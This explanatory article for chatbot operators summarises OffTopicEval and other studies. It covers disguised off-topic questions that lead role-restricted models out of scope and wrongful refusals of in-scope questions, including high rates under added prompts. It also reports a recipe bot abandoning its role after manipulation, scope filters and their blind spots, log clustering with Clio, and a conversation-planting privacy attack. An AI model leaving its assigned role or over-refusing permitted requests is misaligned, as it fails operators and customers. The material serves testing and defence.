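Meta and the British shop discovered only after launch how users could steer their chatbots. An operator can learn part of this beforehand by asking the chatbot questions it should refuse and counting how many it answers. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, September 2025) is a large test of this kind. It measures "operational safety", the paper's term for whether a model with a narrow role answers the questions that belong to the role and refuses the rest.

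### Twenty-one roles and three sets of questions

The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 invented assistants, including one for hotel bookings and one that helps patients prepare for appointments. Each prompt lists the assistant's tasks, what it must not do, rules against manipulation, and a fixed reply for anything out of scope. BankHelper, for example, explains how to check a balance or activate a card, but may not transfer money or give financial advice.

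For each role, ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 multiple-choice questions meant to be in scope. Three people checked them, and the researchers kept only those that all three judged to be in scope.

The plainly off-topic questions came from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test covering subjects such as chemistry, law and astronomy. A small language model removed questions relevant to a role, leaving 3,351.

Another model then rewrote each of these questions for each role, making it look like one of the assistant's routine tasks while still asking for the same fact. An automated check found the original content intact in nearly 99% of the disguised questions. But five models gave the same answer to the original and the BankHelper version only 73–77% of the time, so the rewriting made some questions harder or less clear.

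OffTopicEval tested 20 open (downloadable) models in English, Chinese and Hindi, and six closed models in English only. Each model's score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of the share of in-scope questions it answered and the share of off-topic questions it refused, so the score is low if either share is low. Qwen-3 235B answered 99.05% of the in-scope questions. It refused 99.32% of the plain off-topic questions but only 28.70% of the disguised ones, an average of 64.01%. Its score is therefore 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01), or 77.8.

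### Results

The table gives the English results for the six closed models and the largest model from each open family.

| Model | In-scope questions refused | Plain off-topic questions answered | Disguised off-topic questions answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | under 1% | 5% | 5% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | under 1% | 1% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 2% | 37% | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 27% | under 1% | 24% | 80.0 |
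| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3% | 1% | 63% | 79.9 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 1% | 1% | 71% | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 2% | 7% | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1% | 20% | 64% | 73.3 |
| Phi-4 15B | 5% | 16% | 72% | 70.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 26% | 6% | 82% | 63.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | under 1% | 92% | 22% | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | under 1% | 30% | 96% | 53.9 |

Half of these models answered more than 60% of the disguised questions. For three of the open models, the full results give a failure rate of 83% on disguised questions. The paper's introduction gives 71%, but that is the increase over plain questions. Unusually, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered far more plain questions than disguised ones. The researchers don't explain this, but the model may have treated a plain chemistry question as harmless and the disguised version as suspicious.

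Larger models usually did better, though Qwen-3 8B refused 46% of the disguised questions and the 32B version only 17%. Lei and colleagues conclude that models are easier to lead off-topic if they reason before answering. Their results for plain questions support this: the reasoning versions of Qwen-3 refused 50% on average, and the other versions 74%. The reasoning versions refused slightly more of the disguised questions, 23% against 18%, but only because one of them refused 93%.

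Refusal rates also varied by language. Qwen-3 235B refused 62% of the disguised questions in Hindi, compared with 29% in English. Mistral 24B refused 51% of the in-scope questions in Hindi, so an operator that tested it only in English would have missed a serious problem for Hindi-speaking customers.

Answering one disguised off-topic question also made a chatbot less likely to refuse later off-topic ones. In the role of a human resources assistant, Llama 3.3 normally refused nearly all plain off-topic questions and 69% of disguised ones. After it had answered one disguised question, these rates fell to 53% and 3%. The 69% refusal rate is far above the model's 4% average over all roles, so an operator can't infer its own chatbot's behaviour from a model's average.

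A high score does not prove that a chatbot will stay in its role. Lei and colleagues show ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus each answering a coding question after further rewording, but they withhold the details of their method.

No results for models released in 2026 appear to be available. A June 2026 copy of the *OffTopicEval* code page, from the research group declare-lab, still lists the same six closed models. The nearest recent evidence concerns agents with tools, not customer chatbots. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents 30 tasks with and without set limits, and estimated that they broke the limits in 13.3% to 65.6% of runs, depending on the model. Models that were more skilled at the tasks did not consistently keep to the limits better, so an operator shouldn't assume that a more capable model will stay in its role.

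### Two added prompts

Lei and colleagues tried adding one of two short instructions after each user message. P-ground tells the model to set the message aside, return to the system prompt, and then decide whether to answer. Q-ground tells it to restate the question in its shortest form, which removes much of the disguise from an off-topic question, and then decide.

| Model | Disguised questions answered: no addition / P-ground / Q-ground | In-scope questions refused: no addition / P-ground / Q-ground |
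|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37% / 27% / 25% | 1% / 2% / 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63% / 6% / 29% | 3% / 43% / 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% / 15% / 63% | under 1% / 2% / 9% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 76% / 3% / 27% | 15% / 14% / 11% |
| Phi-4 15B | 72% / 20% / 25% | 5% / 16% / 9% |
| Mistral 24B | 24% / 1% / 11% | 27% / 20% / 24% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 82% / 31% / 81% | 26% / 63% / 7% |

P-ground worked very well for Llama 3.3 and Qwen-3 30B. It also stopped Flash-Lite from answering most disguised questions, but the model then refused 43% of the in-scope ones. In Hindi, P-ground made Mistral 24B refuse 81% of in-scope questions. An operator can add either instruction in a few minutes, but needs to check that the chatbot still answers in-scope questions in every language its customers use.

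The system prompt also made a large difference. The researchers divided it into eight parts and added them one at a time. Mistral 24B refused 31% of the disguised questions with four parts and 72% with five. In BankHelper's prompt, the fifth part contains the rules against manipulation. But the share of in-scope questions wrongly refused rose from 9% with only the first part to 28% with all eight.

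Extra training was less successful. After Lei and colleagues trained Qwen-3 4B on examples of which questions to answer and which to refuse, its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 60% to 3%.

### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment tested models with system prompts, not finished products. The roles were invented, no real customers took part, and none of the assistants had a scope filter. The results therefore can't predict how often people will try to steer a real shop's chatbot out of its role, or how often they will succeed.

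The in-scope questions are the least realistic part of the test. Customers don't ask multiple-choice questions, and a model may refuse one because it looks like an exam, so GPT-4o mini might refuse far fewer than 35% of real customers' in-scope questions. But the test includes only questions that all three checkers agreed on, which leaves out the doubtful cases, where wrong refusals are most likely.

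Some of the plain questions may not have been off-topic for every role. The screening model compared each question with one randomly chosen role, but the researchers then used the question for all 21. For example, a nutrition question that passed screening because it was unrelated to banking could also have been used as an off-topic question for the assistant that supports patients.

The published settings for the open models include a temperature of 0.6 and a single random seed, which suggests that each model was run once per question. If so, the results don't distinguish questions a model always answers from those it answers occasionally.

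### A test that an operator can run

An operator can avoid most of these problems by testing its own chatbot as customers will use it, with its filters and retrieval switched on and its tools connected to test accounts. The operator needs three lists of questions, containing real questions from emails and calls, harmless off-topic questions, and off-topic questions that a tester or a language model has reworded to resemble the chatbot's normal work. It should keep the results for each list separate. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026), a study of Portuguese-language chatbots, likewise used a separate set of questions that the chatbots should not answer.

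The lists need enough different questions to estimate error rates precisely. OffTopicEval has 50 in-scope questions per role, so a model that refuses none of them could still refuse up to about 6% of similar questions. With 300 real questions and no refusals, that upper limit falls to about 1%. If the chatbot answers 10 of 200 disguised questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 9%. The tester should then ask each failed question ten more times, in new sessions, to see how consistently it fails.

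Testing how a chatbot responds when a customer argues requires a conversation rather than a single question. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) has 132 customer service cases in which a language model plays a customer. The simulated customers differ in how they talk and how they react to a refusal, and the assistant can send up to 24 messages in a conversation. In five cases, the correct action depends on whether the customer keeps pushing. An operator could write a few such cases from its own refund or complaints policy.

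The operator should set limits before seeing the results, for example that the chatbot refuses at most 1% of real questions and answers at most 10% of out-of-scope questions disguised as real ones. Zhou treats out-of-scope advice as a separate risk, with tests that engineers repeat when the model, prompt or documents change.

### Signs that a chatbot can be redirected

Testers often look for the following signs, but the evidence behind them varies.

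| Sign | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It answers a harmless off-topic question | Measured directly in OffTopicEval |
| Its refusals change with the wording | Measured directly, with large effects in most models |
| It refuses at first and then complies | Individual cases, and a related experiment on later turns |
| It drops its role | Published examples, without rates |
| It recites its instructions | No measured link with leaving the role |

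If a chatbot answers a harmless off-topic question, its instructions have failed to keep it in its role, but a refusal is much weaker evidence that they work. At its measured refusal rate for plain off-topic questions, Qwen-3 235B would refuse ten in a row 93% of the time, yet it answered 71% of the off-topic questions that were disguised. A tester with time for only a few questions should disguise some of them.

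A refusal followed by an answer can happen by chance. If a chatbot answers an off-topic question in 30% of runs, somebody who asks it twice will see a refusal and then an answer 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). To show that persistence works, the tester has to compare the answer rate after a refusal with the rate in new sessions. Lei and colleagues instead measured how refusals weaken after the model has answered a disguised question.

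*PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a chatbot dropping its role. After a manipulative message, a recipe assistant wrote that it was glad to be free of its restrictions, noted that recycling was outside its scope, and answered a question about recycling anyway. Such a reply clearly shows a problem in that session, but a chatbot can also answer off-topic questions while keeping its name and tone.

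A chatbot reciting its instructions is the weakest sign. The researcher who tested Eurostar's chatbot both read its system prompt and got past its filters, but one case doesn't show that the two tend to occur together. Reciting the instructions breaks a rule only if the chatbot was told to keep them secret, in which case the operator should check whether other rules fail too.

### Scope filters

A scope filter runs separately from the model that writes the answers, so it may still stop a user who has persuaded the chatbot to leave its role. It can check the question, the answer, or the model's internal activity.

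*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes a filter for off-topic messages that Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used internally since September 2024. It compares each message with the chatbot's stated purpose, unlike the keyword filter that would have failed at Amazon. The team used GPT-4o to write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, half of them off-topic, and trained small classifiers on a sample. The classifier takes the operator's system prompt and the new message and estimates the probability that the message is off-topic. If this exceeds a threshold, typically between 0.4 and 0.6, the software refuses the message or redirects the user. The check takes about 0.03 seconds.

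On new pairs from the same synthetic source, the best classifier caught 99% of off-topic messages, and 99% of its alarms were right. Measuring the distance in meaning between the system prompt and the message caught only 42%. Chua and colleagues then tried their classifiers on JailbreakBench, which mixes harmless requests with attempts to make models break their rules. The same classifier caught 68% there, and 76% of its alarms were right. A second design caught 82%, and 84% of its alarms were right. A filter that reads one message at a time can also miss a gradual change of subject over a session.

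An answer check runs after the model writes its reply but before the customer sees it. A classifier or model judge compares the reply with the chatbot's scope, and the software withholds replies that don't fit. This can catch a disguised request, such as one for a Python program. The recipe assistant's reply even stated that it was out of scope. But the operator still pays for a withheld answer, the customer waits longer, and a one-word answer reveals little about the question. Chua and colleagues measured only question filters, so an operator that wants an error rate for an answer check will probably have to grade a sample of its own replies.

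An operator that runs its own model can also filter messages using the numbers the model computes internally as it reads them. Wang and colleagues recorded these numbers for about 30 pairs of requests, one allowed and one forbidden in each pair, and calculated the average difference between the two. A new message gets a high score if its numbers resemble those of the forbidden requests. They report that this filter missed fewer than 1% of attacks and took 0.11 seconds per message, but it is useful only if it also lets honest messages through.

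### Filters trained only on in-scope examples

Nobody can list everything a chatbot shouldn't discuss, so a filter that needs only in-scope examples would be convenient. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) built one for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*. A language model processes text in layers, and a tool called a sparse autoencoder translates the activity in each layer into features that people can often interpret, such as "terms related to acquisitions". The filter takes the ten strongest features in each layer, leaving out those common in all kinds of text. It learns from the in-scope examples which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next. A new message gets a high score if its sequence of features is unusual.

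The table shows how much in-scope text the filter wrongly flagged when Shaheen and Mendelson set it to catch 95% of the off-scope text.

| In-scope text | Off-scope text | Wrongly flagged, smaller model | Wrongly flagged, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 3% | 5% |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 62% | 34% |
| Five kinds of request to a digital assistant | Weather questions and restaurant bookings | 15% | 32% |
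| 150 kinds of request, including banking and customer support | Requests of other kinds | 83% | 48% |

The last row most resembles customer service, and its results are the worst. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to the features being too coarse to distinguish so many specific requests. They also tried an existing method, which compares the original model with a copy trained further on in-scope text. It wrongly flagged under 2% of the newsgroup posts but 56–64% of the text in the last row. None of these tests used disguised questions.

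### How many alarms are right

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages a day, and 1% of them are off-purpose. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest raises 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones (2% of 9,900). It classifies 98% of all messages correctly, but only about one in three of its alarms is right (95 of 293).

In general, if a share s of messages is off-purpose, and the filter catches a share c of them and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of correct alarms is

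sc / (sc + (1 − s)f).

| Off-purpose messages | Correct alarms per 10,000 messages | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | 200 | 5% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 5% | 475 | 190 | 71% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 160 | 92% |

The same filter's alarms are therefore much more likely to be correct in the week of a viral post than in an ordinary week. Published figures often come from tests in which half of the messages are off-topic, so they make a filter look better than it will be in use. The Singapore classifier's 99% results imply that it wrongly flagged about 1% of the on-topic messages. If only 1% of real messages were off-topic, about half of its alarms would be false. At the worst false-alarm rate in Shaheen and Mendelson's results, the filter would flag 8,250 honest messages a day while catching 95 off-topic ones.

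Like a second signal of misuse, a second check on the flagged messages removes most of the false alarms. If a model judge confirms 95% of the correct alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones, about 90 correct and 20 false alarms remain, so 82% of the remaining alarms are correct. The judge reads only 293 messages a day instead of 10,000. However, it may repeat the filter's mistakes if both rely on the same vague description of the scope.

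### The cost of refusing real customers

A 2% false alarm rate per message affects more than 2% of honest sessions, because customers usually send several messages. If a session has five and the errors are independent, 9.6% of honest sessions contain at least one wrong refusal (1 − 0.98⁵). *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025), a study by the security firm Lakera, therefore recommends measuring the share of honest sessions that finish without a block.

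They also found that restrictions in the system prompt can make answers worse without causing any refusals, and suggest comparing answer lengths with and without them. For example, a furniture shop's chatbot might answer a question about cleaning a sofa with one cautious sentence, which is less helpful but wouldn't appear in the logs as a refusal. The shop could also have someone grade the chatbot's answers to 100 real questions with and without the restrictions.

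OffTopicEval's score can mislead an operator about wrongful refusals, because it gives in-scope and off-topic questions equal weight. GPT-4o mini scores 77 and Claude 3.5 Haiku scores 60. Given 9,900 in-scope messages and 100 plainly off-topic ones, GPT-4o mini would wrongly refuse about 3,500 of the in-scope messages and answer two of the off-topic ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku would wrongly refuse about ten and answer 92. Most shops would prefer Claude 3.5 Haiku despite its lower score, if an off-topic answer only uses up a few tokens.

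A shop can also respond to an alarm more mildly than with a refusal. It can let the chatbot answer and record the alarm, ask the customer how the question relates to an order, or offer a human agent. It can keep refusals for subjects where a wrong answer could do harm, such as medical advice. Before switching on a new filter, the shop can run it silently for two weeks and read what it would have blocked.

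### The difficulty of writing down a scope

Every filter depends on someone's description of what the chatbot is for. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a chatbot for scientists who submit protein structures to a public database. Its filter accepts questions on a written list of subjects, such as data formats and validation reports, and declines sales pitches, job applications and spam. It also accepts greetings, which are easy to leave off such a list because they have no subject. A filter that accepted only messages on the listed subjects would turn away a customer who started with "Good morning".

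Subjects also overlap. When Shaheen and Mendelson trained their filter on business news, it accepted some articles that the dataset classed as science and technology. Many of these were about the profits of technology companies, so arguably the filter was right to accept them and the labels were too simple.

A narrow scope makes this easier, and Pfister and colleagues found that it generally also makes a chatbot easier to defend. Chua and colleagues note that the idea of an off-topic message loses much of its meaning if the scope is as broad as "chat about anything". Amazon had already broadened Rufus's scope somewhat by inviting questions about the weather in Rome.

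An operator can find the unclear parts of its scope by having two employees separately label the same 1,000 customer messages. If they disagree about 30, the disagreements outnumber the ten or so messages likely to be off-purpose, and a filter's measured false alarm rate of 2% will depend on whose labels the operator uses. The employees should settle those 30 cases and write the decisions into the scope before anyone trains or buys a filter.

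## Clio and the reading of logs: finding faults and uses nobody listed

Scope filters and replays don't help find a fault or a use that nobody at the company has thought of, because a filter needs a written scope and a replay needs a question that has already failed. Somebody has to go through the logs without knowing what to look for, but a chatbot with 10,000 sessions a week produces more text than its staff can read. Anthropic had this problem on a much larger scale with Claude, and built a tool called Clio that sorts conversations into groups and describes each group. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains the tool in enough detail for an operator to copy most of it.

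### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio takes a sample of conversations and extracts several features, called facets, from each one. A program can compute some of them directly, such as the number of messages. For others, a small model reads the conversation and answers a question, such as what the user's overall request was, in at most two sentences. It is instructed to leave out names, places and other personal details.

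Another program turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. A standard method called k-means then divides these lists into k groups. The analyst chooses the number of groups but not their topics. K-means places k centres among the lists, assigns each list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

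A larger model then names and describes each group. To find what sets the group apart, it reads 50 random summaries from the group and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to its centre. A large sample produces thousands of groups, so a model also proposes broader headings and sorts the groups under them in several levels. An analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to people who want help with a dark comedy. The analyst can also colour a map of all the groups by another facet, such as language.

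Clio protects private information in four ways. The model that summarises conversations has instructions to omit it, and so does the model that describes groups of conversations. The software drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Another check uses a model to read the finished descriptions and remove any that could identify a person or a small organisation.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 chatbot sessions a week could sort them for about five dollars, and would spend far more on staff to read the results.

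### How accurate the groups are

To test Clio, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of them under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a second set, which covered harmful subjects, it placed 84% correctly. The researchers think the drop came partly from Claude's reluctance to write and describe such material.

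People also checked Clio's work on real conversations. The summaries were accurate for 93% of a random sample, and for 98% of conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. On average, 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there. The summaries failed mostly on long conversations about several subjects, where the model left out some of the requests. So if a customer asks about a delivery and then gets the chatbot to write an essay, the summary may leave out the essay, and the analyst may never learn about it.

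The 94% figure applies only to common subjects. The 20 subjects in the test averaged nearly a thousand conversations each, and Clio received the list of subjects before it sorted its groups under them. The test doesn't measure whether Clio would find a fault that affected a dozen people.

### Misuse that one conversation doesn't reveal

Clio exposed misuse that nobody could have recognised from a single conversation. In one large group of conversations, many accounts had asked Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was within Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts and concluded that they were automated and working together to produce spam. In another group, many accounts had used the same complex prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Clio also led staff to accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

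Anthropic removed all these accounts, but only after people had investigated them. It takes no automatic action based on a group alone, because a group may include innocent users.

The groups also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its safety filters. A model scored conversations from 1 to 5 for how worrying they were, and the researchers compared each group's average score with the share that the filters had flagged. The comparison showed that the filters wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of Dungeons & Dragons creatures' combat statistics, and often missed translations of explicit material. A furniture shop could compare its scope filter with a model judge in the same way, and might find that the filter blocks questions about gun cabinets.

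### A week at the furniture shop

Suppose the shop sorts one week's 10,000 sessions by what the customer wanted. As a second facet, the shop has the model record what the chatbot did, including any deadline or price it gave.

| Group | Sessions | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery dates and missing parcels | 4,700 | Gave a date or reported the parcel missing |
| Sizes, materials and care | 2,300 | Described the product |
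| Changing or cancelling an order | 1,400 | Changed the order or passed it to a person |
| Returning goods | 1,000 | Gave 30 days in 800 sessions and 60 days in 200 |
| Greetings and abandoned sessions | 480 | Offered help |
| Essays and computer programs | 120 | Wrote them in 110 sessions and refused in 10 |

An employee can find two problems here in a couple of minutes, although nobody told the software to look for either. The chatbot answers the same question with two different deadlines, so even a reader who doesn't know the returns policy can see that something is wrong. The software puts the essays and programs in their own group because they resemble nothing else in the log.

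Without the second facet, all 1,000 returns questions would have looked the same. Grouping the answers by meaning might not have separated the deadlines, because "you have 30 days" and "you have 60 days" differ by one number and get very similar lists. If the chatbot had always retrieved the old returns page, the table would have shown 60 days for the whole group, and only someone who knew the current rule would have noticed the error.

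### Why a small group can vanish

During the same week, 12 customers asked whether a recalled cot was safe, and the chatbot told them it was. This is the most dangerous fault in the log, but it doesn't appear in the table. The software put the 12 sessions in the group of 2,300 about sizes, materials and care. If a model describes that group from 50 random summaries, there is a 77% chance that none of them mentions the cot. If the software had given the 12 sessions their own group, a minimum group size of 50 would have excluded it.

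The shop could ask for more groups, but then somebody has to read them all, and different wordings might still scatter the cot questions. It would do better to run the tool again on part of the log. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had a model pick out conversations related to politics and voting, and sorted only those. Among perhaps 150 furniture sessions that mention safety, 12 about one cot would be easy to see. But this method only finds surprises within subjects that somebody has already thought to check, such as safety.

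Requiring a minimum number of accounts per group can also hide misuse. If three people had asked for all 120 essays and programs, a minimum of 20 customers would have deleted their group. Anthropic therefore switches off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check when it uses Clio to investigate abuse. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding a single extreme case and can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent.

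### Outside researchers and badly worded questions

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial with research teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote its own questions, which Claude answered for about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only the resulting groups and counts, so they had no transcripts to check if a poorly worded question produced misleading groups. They had first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. But people use the chatbots in WildChat more casually, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

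Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns particularly about questions that assume a problem. A model that has to criticise every conversation will find a fault in each, however small. If the furniture shop asks "What did the chatbot do wrong in this session?", it will get 10,000 faults. The question should allow "nothing notable" as an answer.

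Group descriptions can also be exaggerated, because Clio's instructions encourage the model to describe harmful behaviour plainly, including in group names. A group called "customers misled about refunds" may consist mostly of people disappointed by a correct answer. A shop has an advantage over the outside researchers because its staff can check the description against some of the transcripts.

### Two samples for human readers

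People who build chatbots often recommend reading, at every review, at least 100 transcripts recorded since the last one, because a new fault can't appear in older transcripts. If staff pick 100 of the furniture shop's sessions at random, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one wrong returns deadline, a 70% chance of seeing an essay or program, and an 11% chance of seeing the recalled cot.

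A random sample also lets staff estimate how common bad answers are. If 4 of 100 transcripts contain one, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 10%. With 12 of 300, it narrows to about 2% to 7%. The sample has to be random, so staff can't skip long sessions or those in a language they don't read.

To find causes, staff should read a separate sample of unusual sessions, such as the longest ones and those that got low ratings, include a refusal by the chatbot, or lie far from the centre of any group. A hundred of these may contain 45 bad answers, which gives staff much more to work with than four. For each bad answer, they should note the first thing that went wrong. If the chatbot retrieves the wrong page, misquotes it and then argues with the customer, repairing the search may also fix the other two problems.

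Staff should not pool the two samples to calculate an error rate. In the random sample, 12 of 300 sessions are bad, or 4%. Adding 45 bad sessions from 100 unusual ones makes 57 out of 400, or 14%. If staff read 200 unusual sessions the next month and find 90 bad ones, the pooled rate rises to 20%. The manager will think the chatbot is getting worse, when the rate rose only because staff read more unusual sessions.

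### Correcting a model judge

A model judge can grade all 10,000 of a week's answers, but it makes mistakes, so the share of answers it flags is not the share that are bad. Suppose it flags 8%. When the shop tested it on answers that people had already graded, it caught 80% of the bad ones and cleared 95% of the good ones. At those rates, in a week with 400 bad answers, it would flag about 320 of them and about 480 good ones, which together make up the 8%, although only 4% of the answers are bad.

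| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Good answers | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The shop knows only the bottom row and has to work backwards. If every answer were good, the judge would still flag 5%. If every answer were bad, it would flag 80%. The true rate is therefore

(share flagged − share of good answers flagged) / (share of bad answers flagged − share of good answers flagged),

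which is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04. Only 4% of the answers are bad, half the share that the judge flagged.

Uncorrected figures also understate changes. If the judge flags 11% the following month, the increase looks modest, but the corrected rate has doubled from 4% to 8%.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the 5% rate at which the judge wrongly flags good answers. If the shop tested the judge on 200 good answers and it wrongly flagged 10, the 95% confidence interval for that 5% runs from 2.4% to 9%, so the true rate of bad answers could be from zero to about 7%. The catch rate matters less. If the judge caught 32 of 40 bad answers in the test, its catch rate could be from 64% to 91%, but the corrected rate would only vary from 5% to 3.5%.

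People would have to grade about 1,000 randomly sampled answers to find 40 bad ones, and those grades alone would be enough to estimate the current rate of bad answers at about 3% to 5%. The judge therefore adds little in the first week. It saves work in later weeks if its error rates stay the same, but a new fault may change them by producing a kind of bad answer that the judge misses, so people should keep grading a few new answers each week.

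They can do this by reading separate random samples of the flagged and the cleared answers, then multiplying the share of bad answers in each sample by the size of its group. If 40 of 100 flagged answers are bad and 1 of 100 cleared ones is, the shop has about 0.40 × 800 + 0.01 × 9,200 = 412 bad answers. Unlike the pooled figure, this estimate is valid because the shop knows how many answers each sample represents. But with only one bad answer in the cleared sample, the 9,200 cleared answers could contain anywhere from a handful of bad ones to about 500, so most of the reading time should go to them.

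The judge also needs the right answer to check against, so the shop should give it the current policy instead of the page that the chatbot retrieved. If the judge has only the retrieved page, it will approve the 60-day deadline, because that old page supports it.

For its study of Claude Code, METR had Claude estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, and checked similar estimates against known times from an earlier study of developers. Anthropic reports that the estimates correlated with the known times. That is encouraging for comparing tasks with each other, but estimates can correlate well with the real times even if every estimate is twice as long.

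### Ratings, swearing and silence

Customers' reactions cost nothing to collect and can help staff choose which sessions to read, but they are incomplete, as are other signals. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, quotes an expert who expects people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

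| Signal | What it catches | What it misses or wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|
| Low ratings | Answers that customers recognise as bad | Misses believable errors; includes correct answers that customers dislike |
| Swearing | Sessions where the chatbot keeps failing | Misses polite customers; includes anger about a late parcel |
| Repeated questions | Refusals and misunderstandings | Misses people who leave after one attempt; includes useful clarification |
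| Requests for a human | Tasks the chatbot can't complete | Misses people who don't know they can ask; includes those who never wanted a chatbot |

Two early results from the outside studies of Claude show why these signals need interpretation. The Stanford group found that friction was common but often productive, because it led people to explain what they wanted more clearly. The Oxford group found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. A shop's customers will also push back when its chatbot correctly tells them that their 30 days have passed.

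Operators can also change a signal by accident. If the shop moves the "talk to a person" button somewhere less visible, requests for a human will fall, and a manager may conclude that the chatbot is solving more problems.

None of the four signals detects a customer who gives up without saying so. That customer's transcript may look the same as the transcript of someone who got the right delivery date and closed the window. If 9,000 of the week's sessions ended without a rating, a complaint or a request for a human, and 5% of those customers had given up, the signals would miss 450 people the shop had failed.

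To find some of these customers, the shop can look at what they did next. If 7% of chatbot users normally phone within three days, but 22% of those who tried to change an order do, the chatbot is probably failing at order changes. The shop can also check how many customers finish the task they came for, such as booking a return. These checks still miss anyone who went to a competitor. To reach them, the shop could email a small random sample of silent customers and ask whether they got what they needed, though those who reply may not be typical.

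### The privacy objection

Customers tell chatbots their names and addresses, and sometimes why they need a special mattress or can't pay a bill. Many don't expect an employee to read this, and some would write less if they did. Tamkin and colleagues ran an automated check on a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations and found that about 10% contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. The share in a shop's logs is probably higher, because customers have to identify their orders.

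The usual reply is that customers also suffer if nobody reads the transcripts. The 12 people who asked about the cot have more to gain from the shop finding that answer than from keeping their question private. This justifies reading some transcripts for a specific purpose, but not letting every employee browse them.

Tools like Clio reduce how much people need to read. A model used to check for identifying information found it in 10% of 5,000 conversations, 1.5% of their model-written summaries, and none of the final group descriptions. The checking model had correctly classified 98% of a set of test examples.

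Anthropic later gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the group descriptions in the three outside studies. According to Anthropic, they identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from a local copy of Clio by planting conversations in its input. They doubt that the Imperial audit rules out such an attack. Anthropic says planting conversations is possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain.

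If a shop doesn't publish its group descriptions, careless or curious staff are a greater risk than planted conversations. The shop can still test whether its tool leaks customer details by putting invented names and order numbers into test sessions and searching the descriptions for them.

Stronger privacy also makes faults harder to find. After the audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per group, which will protect people better but hide more small groups. To repair a fault, an operator needs at least one full transcript, not just a description, so that it can replay the failure. It also has to know which customers got the wrong answer if it is going to warn or refund them.

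Anthropic handles this conflict by separating the two uses. Researchers see only descriptions of groups, while a few authorised safety staff can trace results to accounts. A shop could do the same on a smaller scale by showing most employees only the groups and counts, and letting two or three named people open transcripts, with names and addresses masked and a record of who opened what. To warn the customers who asked about the cot, the software could message all 12 accounts without anybody reading their sessions. The shop should tell customers about both kinds of access, because a notice that mentions only anonymous statistics would mislead them.

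An operator that rents its model can't leave this work to the supplier. Anthropic's three outside studies excluded business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through its API, as a shop's chatbot would. Rao and colleagues also note that privacy promises to business customers can prevent suppliers from sharing what they see.

### What NIST found missing

Rao and colleagues based their report on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six categories, all of which apply to customer chatbots.

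| Category | A fault it should catch in a customer chatbot |
|---|---|
| Functionality | The chatbot gives an old returns deadline |
| Operations | Some servers produce worse answers than others |
| Human factors | Customers give up without telling anyone |
| Security | A stranger gets a reset link for somebody else's account |
| Compliance | A support email doesn't disclose that AI wrote it |
| Large-scale impacts | A city's chatbot leads many landlords to refuse housing vouchers |

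Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published research, and Rao and colleagues suggest that the subject may be underexplored.

The report's main finding is that operators have no trusted standard to follow. Participants were often unsure what to measure, how to establish a normal level of performance, and what to do when they found an anomaly. Many also lacked a reliable set of correct answers to check the chatbot's against. The report lists these problems but doesn't recommend a procedure, so operators can't yet claim that their monitoring meets a NIST standard for chatbots.

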